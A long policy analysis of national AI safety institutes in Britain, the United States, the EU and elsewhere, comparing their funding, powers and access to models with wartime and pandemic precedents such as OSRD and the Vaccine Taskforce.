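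Outside opinion of the institute is mostly favourable. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) notes that it was the only non-US body that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. The article also credits the institute with bringing together more than 100 experts to write the *International AI Safety Report*. Cavanaugh also co-wrote the article with Camilleri, and he is a fellow at GovAI, a research centre which that article describes as part of the network around the institute, so the two articles are not fully independent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose MPs come from three parties, similarly calls the institute "an internationally recognised centre of expertise".

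### What it copied

The feature the institute copied most closely was the Vaccine Taskforce's outside chair. Hogarth, like the taskforce's chair Kate Bingham, was an investor who knew the industry and reported directly to the prime minister. Bingham left after seven months, but Hogarth was still chair in late 2026, more than three years after his appointment. By then the chair was no longer an emergency post, and he had professional managers under him.

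Access to the prime minister has also depended on people who held two jobs or moved between them. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until September 2026. De Zoete held the adviser's job before becoming the institute's director. These links help explain how a letter could reach Burnham on a Sunday and become government policy the next day. In 1941, by contrast, four codebreakers at Bletchley had to go around their superiors to tell Churchill they needed typists.

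The institute has hired from AI companies and universities for its senior research posts too. One of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind, and the other, Chris Summerfield, runs a laboratory at the University of Oxford. Just as the Vaccine Taskforce needed industry experts who could tell whether a company would deliver, the institute needs people who know how companies train and test models, because a company's own researchers will understand a new model better than any outsider.

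Ilott and Leung describe the institute as a "start-up in government". The institute published its software early so that others could use and improve it, and offered rewards to outsiders who devised new tests. It also built the capacity to test several models at once, which is useful when competing companies release models within weeks of each other.

#### Conflict-of-interest rules

Hogarth had invested in AI companies. Before he started, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The government said that all measures to deal with his conflicts of interest would apply from his first day and that it would make regular checks as the taskforce's work changed.

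This was stricter than the arrangement for Moncef Slaoui, who kept his GSK shares while he helped to lead the American vaccine programme. But Hogarth's published terms were less complete than Bingham's, which had covered her firm's funds. The government gave the sale of Hogarth's personal holdings only as an example of what he had agreed to, and did not mention his venture capital fund, Plural.

The institute's website lists the former employers of several senior staff but not the rules that apply to those staff. When Leung gave up her full-time posts, she became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A university fellowship is a milder conflict of interest than shares in an AI company. The institute also relies on the companies it tests to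 keep giving it models, which is a more basic problem that selling shares can't remove.

### How voluntary access works

Leading AI companies promised in 2023 to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. In rough outline, a company under this arrangement lets the institute test a model before release, and the results inform both the company and the government. The company then decides what to change and when to release the model. Ilott and Leung stress that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. The institute keeps some results secret because they contain sensitive material.

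If a company declines to share a model before release, the institute cannot compel it to do so or delay the release. It can test the public version afterwards, as it regularly does with other models. By then people may already be misusing the model, and if the company has released it with open weights, nobody can recall it. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will report incidents, or that anything will happen if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Frances Kelsey, the American drug reviewer, could keep thalidomide off the market by withholding her approval, whereas an institute official who found a comparable danger could only warn the company and ministers.

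Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They get expert testing, and a company that refused might have to explain why to MPs. On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute and other matters, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

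The most serious interruptions so far came from the US government. In June 2026 President Trump imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, the controls restricted British access for three weeks and also cut off the institute. In September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished reviewing them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days, and conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted.

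A British legal power to demand models might have helped in September, when the White House had only made a request. It would have been much less useful in June, because Anthropic, which has its headquarters in the United States, would have faced conflicting orders from two governments.

#### Slow progress towards a law

Ilott and Leung reported in 2024 that the government planned to give the institute a legal basis, and called this critical to its power and independence. Two years later the institute still had no legal basis. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons committee that he was still considering the full range of possible measures. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

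Later that month the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that it would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with penalties for those that refused. The powers could apply to a foreign developer if, for example, it counted as a critical supplier because a British energy company used its model. The bill had not become law by 30 November.

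Smith objects that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny and that it could delay British access to new models. She cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. Her complaint about scrutiny is strong, since Parliament had little time to examine very broad powers. The figures are weaker evidence about delay, because the UK had no such inspection power when companies held back the 7 percent. Even if EU AI rules explained the whole difference between the two figures, they would have affected only another 4 percent of releases.

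The Commons committee wants more than access, and its report of 18 November lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of any power to stop a model's release. The committee thinks ministers who answer to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable. The institute would then supply the evidence, and someone else would enforce the rules. Burnham has since suggested that independent experts could work inside AI companies, but as the start of an international conversation, not as a British legal requirement.

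### Nothing to buy and nothing to count

The Vaccine Taskforce could offer drug companies large orders, so those that wanted a contract had a good reason to show its experts their data. By December 2020 it had signed contracts with an expected cost of £2.9 billion, about 44 times the institute's annual budget. The institute places no comparable orders with AI companies and is closer to a free service that they can choose to use.

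The British government as a whole does buy AI, so it could make early access for the institute a condition of large contracts. Coleman and Lawrence suggest instead that Britain offer American companies sites and electricity for data centres, which they are short of, in return for guaranteed access to the best models. The companies might accept, but Britain would first have to speed up connections to the grid. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that a large data centre is worth 19 percent less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because it takes longer to connect.

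The institute also has no product to buy, so it has no measure of success like the Vaccine Taskforce's count of approved doses. Its founding mission was to "prevent surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and nobody can count surprises that did not happen. It tested 16 models in its first year, but that number measures effort, much like NHS Test and Trace's count of phone calls. It does not show whether the tests found the most important dangers or whether companies fixed them.

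The mission gives at least one hard test. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". A fairer reading than the literal one, in which the institute had not expected it either, is that the institute could not prevent the surprise but told the prime minister about it while there was still time to respond. The institute could make its work easier to judge in future by publishing dated forecasts of what AI models will be able to do, then reporting how many came true.

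Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to study how countries could verify each other's promises about AI. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, a real danger if it takes on all this work. The government has already asked it to develop international standards and offered its expertise to other countries.

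### The AI Taskforce of 2026

On 24 July 2026 Burnham's government announced another AI taskforce and again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. Patrick Vallance, who proposed the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, chairs the new body. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says the Vaccine Taskforce had taught the government the value of "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". Vallance reports to Burnham, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the new taskforce, and its staff answer to Narayan and the head of the civil service.

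The new taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and is supposed to spread the use of AI in public services and help the economy grow, while the institute tests models and studies their risks. The government combined versions of both jobs in the first taskforce in April 2023 and separated them that November. The two jobs are now in the same office again, but in separate organisations.

Several people connect the institute and the taskforce. Ollie Ilott, the institute's former director, runs the taskforce from day to day, and Leung advises it on security. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported Ilott's appointment in August. These connections should help the taskforce take the institute's findings seriously. But officials who are promoting a model across government may not welcome evidence that it is dangerous, and the institute and the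 taskforce now work for the same prime minister. The Atomic Energy Commission had a sharper conflict because it both promoted and licensed reactors. A law that let the institute publish its findings without ministers' approval would reduce the risk.

In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute's scientists with the codebreakers of Bletchley Park and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". But his taskforce has a much broader purpose than Bletchley or the Vaccine Taskforce had. A department could meet a target for using AI by buying software that its staff rarely open.

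Coleman and Lawrence make a similar criticism. They argue that the Vaccine Taskforce succeeded because it had measurable aims, wide powers, its own budget and permission to take risks, and they want the new taskforce to have the same. They would give it power over departments that hold up AI projects and a single mission, which is to obtain a lasting guarantee that Britain can use advanced AI before this parliament ends. That mission would be easier to check than a promise to transform public services. But a guarantee from the companies would not be enough, because the US government could override it with new export controls.

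## What the US centre and other national AI institutes copied and lacked

The United States put its AI institute inside an existing agency, much as it had built NASA around NACA. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. By late 2026 the institute had changed its name twice and lost two directors in one year. It employed some of the government's best AI specialists but had about an eighth of the British institute's budget and little say in how the government treated the models it tested.

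### Three names in three years

TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute formally opened in February 2024 under Elizabeth Kelly. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that NIST refused to publish the agreements because of "commercial sensitivities". In November 2024, a year after the US institute was announced, it and its British counterpart published a joint test of an Anthropic model.

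In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a Commerce Department statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the centre to concentrate on security risks and foreign models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the centre was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but kept testing models. In the autumn of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

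By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its two older agreements. Companies often gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff could see what the models could do when they did not refuse.

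The centre published only a few of these results, mostly on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. The halt was delayed or incomplete, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the press first reported the order. But in November an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

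This makes NIST's proposed target for the centre awkward. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes measuring the centre's performance by the number of evaluation reports it publishes, with a target of eight in 2027 if Congress increases its funding and four if not.

The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, CyberScoop reported. Kate Bingham, by contrast, had agreed a six-month term with the prime minister before she joined the Vaccine Taskforce. Researchers who saw what happened to Burns may want a similar agreement before they leave a company for the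 government.

### Compared with earlier American bodies

| Feature | Earlier bodies | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money | OSRD's annual budget grew 23-fold in two years | $10 million a year for three years, plus a loan |
| Hiring authority | NASA could fill 260 posts outside civil service rules | Mostly federal pay scales, with some special authority |
| Presidential access | OSRD's director answered to the president | Part of an agency within the Commerce Department; informal reporting to the White House since autumn 2026 |
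| Inherited laboratories | NASA received three large laboratories and engineers already working on space flight | NIST's laboratories and measurement experts, but few AI specialists |
| Power over suppliers | OSRD and NASA awarded large contracts | Voluntary agreements |

#### Money

The centre received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, as it had in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brought its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The loan explains why the Associated Press puts the British institute's funding at about eight times the centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the American centre has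 a few dozen.

Vannevar Bush's research committee had $6.2 million in its first year, or roughly $100 million in 2022 dollars. The larger difference was that Bush's budget then grew quickly as his staff found more work worth doing, while the centre's regular funding did not change as companies released far more capable models.

#### Hiring

NIST's budget submission asks for 34 more posts at the centre, and nearly all the technical ones would pay either $143,913 or $169,279. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and pay senior researchers at least five times the cap. FAS had reason to stress the gap because it was arguing for a new laboratory, but the gap is plainly large. NASA's exemption in 1958 let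 it pay a few people 20 percent more than the highest ordinary grade. With the same exemption today, the centre would still pay people with new doctorates far less than AI companies often do.

NIST has other ways to hire. It can pay some senior scientists above the usual cap and already has authority to recruit critical technical experts, which a Senate bill would extend to 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, also offers guest researcher positions and work with non-profit groups. It describes the centre as "a startup within government" and lists an office in San Francisco, where many candidates already live.

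These methods brought in good people. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and Transformer reports that many consider the centre's staff among the strongest technical people in Washington. The centre's experience suggests a government can attract a small expert team without matching company salaries, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could recruit several hundred people this way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the centre needed to bring people in for "tours of duty", as the US Digital Service had done, and that this would take more money.

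#### Access to the president

The centre played only a minor part in the June 2026 decision to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence. Several of the president's senior advisers and some business leaders competed to shape the decision. An executive order of 2 June had already directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. According to Budd's letter, the order let the head of the National Security Agency decide whether to share the results with companies.

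In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. It would bring the officials closer to the president, but he had just given the job of coordinating AI policy to a separate Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

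Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters of the move hoped for more influence and money. Both outcomes are plausible. The US Digital Service benefited greatly from its place in the White House, then lost its purpose when the president changed. The risk is greater for a body that judges products, because if it no longer publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened them.

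#### Laboratories

NIST had 2,729 posts in 2026, with laboratories for materials, physics, engineering, communications and information technology. Its staff know how to design measurements that others can repeat, which helps when two tests of the same model disagree, and how to get competing companies to agree on a standard. But only 93 of those posts were in its AI programme. NACA's engineers had a space capsule in mind before NASA opened, but few people at NIST had trained or attacked a large AI model.

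The host agency also faces cuts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 request would reduce funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and that a House committee proposed slightly less. Within that smaller total, the centre's funding would grow from $11 million to $28 million (the earlier budget submission gave $27 million). Other laboratories would therefore have to shrink, which may make the centre unpopular with their staff.

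#### Power over suppliers

The centre can't offer AI companies large orders or stop a release. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to it. Companies that take part get free testing, as in Britain, and a single point of contact in the government. But when the Mythos dispute began, the government's real power was an export control, which other officials held.

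### Was a small body enough?

There is a good case for a small centre, beginning with its original task. NIST mostly develops methods and voluntary standards, and companies and universities do much of the work on its committees. A few dozen experts backed by a large measurement agency may be enough for that role. The centre can also borrow specialists in chemical, biological and cyber threats from other agencies through a joint taskforce. Its 40 evaluations show that it was more than a token office.

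The think tank IFP wants a much larger centre but concedes two points in favour of a small one: the government can use a good set of tests for many years after paying to build it, and companies are already good at measuring the general abilities of their own models.

The case that the government underfunded the centre rests on the tasks it added later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration gave the centre seventeen tasks, including looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models and tracking AI progress around the world. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do all of them, or $26 million for a limited version. At IFP's assumed cost of about $350,000 a year per employee, including overheads, the centre's 2026 budget of $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

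IFP based its staffing estimates partly on the British institute, which helps explain why its $84 million figure is close to that institute's budget. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of government spending to AI testing as Britain does. This comparison is weak because testing a model does not cost ten times as much in a country with a government ten times as large. The $26 million estimate is more persuasive because the administration independently asked for almost the same amount before the release of Mythos. By that estimate, the centre had little more than half the money that even a modest version needed.

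Transformer reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several recent models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported its findings privately or concentrated on what models could do rather than on weaknesses in their safeguards, but the difference is consistent with the gap in staff between the two.

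The centre was probably big enough for standards work but too small for the jobs it had by 2026. More money would not have solved its main problem that June, which was that the people making the decision largely ignored the centre even though it had tested the model.

In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that sum. Commerce could give the centre more money without Congress, since IFP estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's main laboratory account is flexible. The low budget was therefore partly the executive branch's choice.

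FAS proposes a national AI laboratory that a contractor would run for the Commerce Department, free of federal pay limits. This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's arrangement, and FAS cites NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as a model. But NASA received that laboratory with about 2,300 staff, while a new one would start with none. FAS says recent examples took about 18 months to set up. The department would still need its own experts to tell the contractor what to study and to judge the results.

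### The EU AI Office and three smaller institutes

The European Union started with legal power, which the American centre lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which runs the EU AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

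The Commission created the office in 2024 around officials who already worked on digital policy. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists. The law lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. The Commission is thus trying to be an informed buyer of evaluations. This is quicker than hiring a large testing team, but the office still needs enough engineers of its own to defend its findings when companies challenge them. It may soon have to do so. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

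Japan, Singapore and Canada also built on existing organisations. Japan put its institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024. Three months later, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada set up its institute in November with C$50 million over five years, some of it for research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds university scientists.

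For a small country this is a sensible way to get experts quickly. It resembles OSRD's decision to leave scientists in their universities, and it has the same weakness. If the researchers move to other subjects when a grant ends, the government loses the people who can explain their reports.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two companies gave private organisations closer access than the American centre's agreements appear to provide. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the agreements OpenAI then made with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with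 OpenAI, which can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used this access to estimate from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. No test of a finished model could have established that so directly. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

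These evaluators are more independent than the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration, because the AI companies do not employ them or decide their promotions. They can add to state capacity if officials use their reports to decide what to investigate. This gives a government with few specialists expert work without hiring anyone.

But the evaluators do not work for the government, and a company can end or narrow its agreement with them when it expires. The evaluators also recruit from the same small group of people as the public institutes. If officials cannot see the redacted evidence, or have nobody who could understand it, they must trust both the company and the evaluator. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, the Associated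 Press reported, so private evaluators are standing in for the state.

According to Transformer, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would move the US centre out of NIST and have it license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models. Companies would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for the centre, which would need some of that money to hire people who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

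## Whether the precedents transfer to AI

The AI institutes borrowed particular features of earlier bodies, such as an outside chair or an existing host agency. Other people have used the same history to argue for much larger government AI programmes, usually invoking the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Their proposals range from building a machine that can outthink people to building a shared computing platform for scientists.

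### From an AGI race to the Genesis Mission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, sent Congress its annual report on 19 November 2024 (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) (The Washington Times, 2024). The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking.

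The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, MeriTalk reports, and a "DX" rating for AI projects, the highest priority for American defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before other work. But the commission gave no specific funding plans, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. Its proposal borrowed the Manhattan Project's urgency and priority over other customers, but left out government ownership. The Army owned the plants that made the project's uranium and plutonium, whereas a multiyear contract with an AI company would not by itself give the government ownership of a model.

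A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department must build a platform that combines its supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where AI can direct experiments. It had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

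The energy secretary, Chris Wright, also invoked Apollo. His department said the mission would double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year. The order doesn't specify a measure of productivity. If officials count published papers, the count could double without scientists learning twice as much.

Genesis is closer in design to OSRD than to the bomb project, because it covers many problems at once and pays teams in existing institutions to work on them. The Department of Energy's first awards, $320 million in December 2025, went largely to its own national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). A later call offered $293 million. The department had received more than 5,000 proposals by June 2026 (Axios, 2026, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*) and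 had 297 projects by October (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The October awards included $159 million for second-phase projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

Spending on Genesis so far does not support the administration members' comparisons of its scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which McKenzie (2025) reported. The first awards and the later call total $613 million, while NASA spent nearly $6 billion in a single year of the 1960s, before adjusting for inflation. OSRD's spending in its second year is a closer match, at roughly $670 million in 2022 dollars.

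The largest contribution came from industry. In October 2026 eleven companies promised AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is about eight times the $293 million call. OSRD paid companies for research, but these companies are supplying the government with tools they hope it will keep using. Credits can cost a company much less than their stated value.

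Genesis also lacks secure funding. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order. Darío Gil, the official in charge, told Axios that the mission would last only if Congress provided more money for research and put the programme into law. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that by November he was denying reports that his office had diverted other research funds to Genesis. The figures for money, proposals and projects show that the department can attract researchers and companies, but not that science has become more productive.

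### The wartime office as an alternative model

Gross and Sampat think that people who want a new Manhattan Project often have the wrong precedent in mind. They call OSRD as a whole "many moonshots pursued all at once". Its contracts for fission research totaled about $19 million, less than 4 percent of its wartime spending. The Army took over the fission work in May 1943, and by then it was mainly a problem of engineering and production.

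*The World War II crisis innovation model* compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with OSRD and with modern problems. It builds on a 2010 article by the economists David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, who argued that neither project was a good model for research on climate change because both had a specific technical goal and one government customer. The AI column below extends the paper's comparison to AI.

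| Question | OSRD | Manhattan Project and Apollo | Covid-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal one specific technology? | No | Yes | No | Only for an AGI programme |
| Who are the customers? | Many, within the military | One | Many | Many, mostly private |
| Does coordination with other agencies or countries help? | Yes | Not much | Yes | Yes |
| Must users change how they work? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
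| Do private firms play a large part in deployment? | No | No | In some areas | Yes |

AI has more in common with Covid-19 than with the atomic bomb, and the pandemic response shows that a single large project can leave important problems unaddressed. Operation Warp Speed helped produce vaccines quickly. But Gross and Sampat point out that no similar programme existed for tests, treatments, contact tracing or school safety, and that nobody sorted good evidence from bad among the many new papers. They think a body like OSRD could have identified the most important questions and assigned the research. A government that put all its AI money into one very capable model might leave similar gaps in testing, security and preparation for misuse.

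### Checking the conditions

Gross and Sampat think the wartime model suits urgent crises with many problems to solve, though they do not offer a formal checklist. They also stress how much OSRD relied on existing science and on its close work with the military.

The case for urgency varies by proposal. Genesis aims to speed up science over ten years. That is worthwhile, but it isn't a crisis in their sense, since they describe crisis research as a way to limit losses. The best case for urgency comes from the British institute's warning in November 2026 that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. That was an uncertain forecast, whereas German armies had already defeated France when OSRD's work began in earnest. The commission's case rests on a race with China. In 1942 the US military pressed for faster work on the bomb because it thought Germany was probably building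 one too, but Germany was nowhere near succeeding. A race can justify a crash programme only if the government has good evidence about its rival, and it should keep checking that evidence after the programme starts.

AI meets the condition of presenting many problems at once. Governments need to test models for cyber and biological risks, protect the models from theft, learn how to control more capable systems, and prepare public services for their effects. These tasks require different specialists, so it would be useful to have a central office that funds several groups and identifies work that nobody is doing. An AGI programme seems more like the Manhattan Project because it has one goal, but its success would be harder to judge than a bomb test, since experts could disagree for years about whether a system matches people at everything.

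AI safety has less existing science to build on than AI development does. Crisis research has to draw on what Conant called "the basic knowledge at hand". Companies know how to make models more capable, although much of that knowledge is private. The science of controlling much more capable models is far less certain, as the British institute warned in its letter. Work on better tests for existing models may therefore resemble wartime radar research, where researchers improved something they already understood. Work on controlling future models may be closer to the early uranium research, where more money and better management did not bring quick results.

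It is also unclear who the committed user would be. OSRD's researchers worked with officers who knew what they needed and could order the finished device. The prime minister reads the British institute's advice, but the American centre seems to have had little influence when the White House restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The 5,000 proposals for Genesis are weak evidence of willing users, because scientists may apply for the money without planning to rely on the platform. Regular use by scientists who receive no Genesis money would be better evidence.

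### Private markets, moving targets and judging

Even where these conditions hold, the AI industry differs from most of the earlier ones. The military was what Gross and Sampat call an "anchor customer" for radar companies, and only governments wanted Moon rockets. AI companies sell to businesses and the public, so they can refuse a government contract and still grow.

But some earlier bodies also worked with companies that did not depend on them. OSRD won over reluctant firms by changing its patent terms, and the Vaccine Taskforce made up for small orders by being a helpful customer. A government can similarly offer AI companies electricity, sites or secure testing. It can also use the law to stop a release or gain access to a laboratory, but legal powers are less useful for making a company's best researchers work on a problem the government has chosen.

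A secret national AI project would also disrupt the private market. During the war the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and at the peak more than half of the patents in some fields were under such orders. Gross and Sampat report that the orders mostly kept sensitive technology out of public view. The orders also stopped firms from selling inventions and made it harder for others to build on them. Secrecy would probably do more harm in AI, because so many businesses already use it.

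The second difference is how quickly the target changes. Apollo's destination never changed, while AI companies release new models within months of each other. If a government needs a year to design a test and a company releases a model every four months, three models will have appeared by the time the test is ready.

This objection is stronger against Apollo than against the other precedents. Bletchley had to keep up with changes to Enigma, and radar researchers kept improving their sets instead of working towards one final design. Both groups could adapt because they had permanent teams and regular contact with users. Reusable software such as the British institute's Inspect should also help AI testers adapt. But Bletchley could not read German submarine messages for about ten months in 1942, and an AI institute that fell that far behind would be testing models that companies had already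 replaced.

The third difference, and the most serious for the institutes, is that most of the earlier bodies built or bought something, while the institutes mainly judge what companies build. Good buyers must also judge well, as the Vaccine Taskforce's experts did when they rejected the Imperial vaccine, and the institutes can reasonably copy how the earlier bodies recruited experts and obtained companies' data. But a buyer who finds a fault can refuse to pay, while an institute needs a regulator's power to get a similar effect. Frances Kelsey's office at the FDA is therefore a better precedent for that part of an institute's work than any crash programme.

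### Taskforces as a general method

British ministers have tried to apply the Vaccine Taskforce's methods well beyond science. On 20 January 2026 Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the prime minister, promised taskforces that could hire more flexibly, skip some approvals, buy faster and deal directly with Number 10. He cited the Vaccine Taskforce and the passport office's recovery from delays.

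In *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, an article for the Institute for Government, Keenan objected that these two successes offer different lessons. The Vaccine Taskforce accepted high risks and relied on outside experts, while the passport office improved by fixing the details of an ordinary system. Keenan also pointed out that officials who bought protective equipment in the pandemic had worked outside normal rules too, with scandalous results. More broadly, she worried that ministers would spend their time on special teams and neglect the rules that made those teams necessary.

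The government's plan also left out one of the Vaccine Taskforce's main advantages, a large budget of its own. Ministers told the House of Lords in February that the new taskforces would use existing budgets, with faster approval and higher delegated spending limits if necessary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vaccine Taskforce* (2026). They had not decided how many to create. A taskforce that must take its money from other programmes will find it much harder to fund several options when most may fail.

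In July Andy Burnham's government announced an AI Taskforce, and in September it added three more taskforces, on the cost of living, public control and community renewal. Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, chairs all three. In *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, Keenan cautiously welcomed them because they had a powerful minister, sat at the centre of government and dealt with problems that no single department could solve. But she reported "taskforce fatigue" among officials who had seen new teams duplicate their work or ignore what they knew. "Taskforce" is not a formal category and brings no particular powers.

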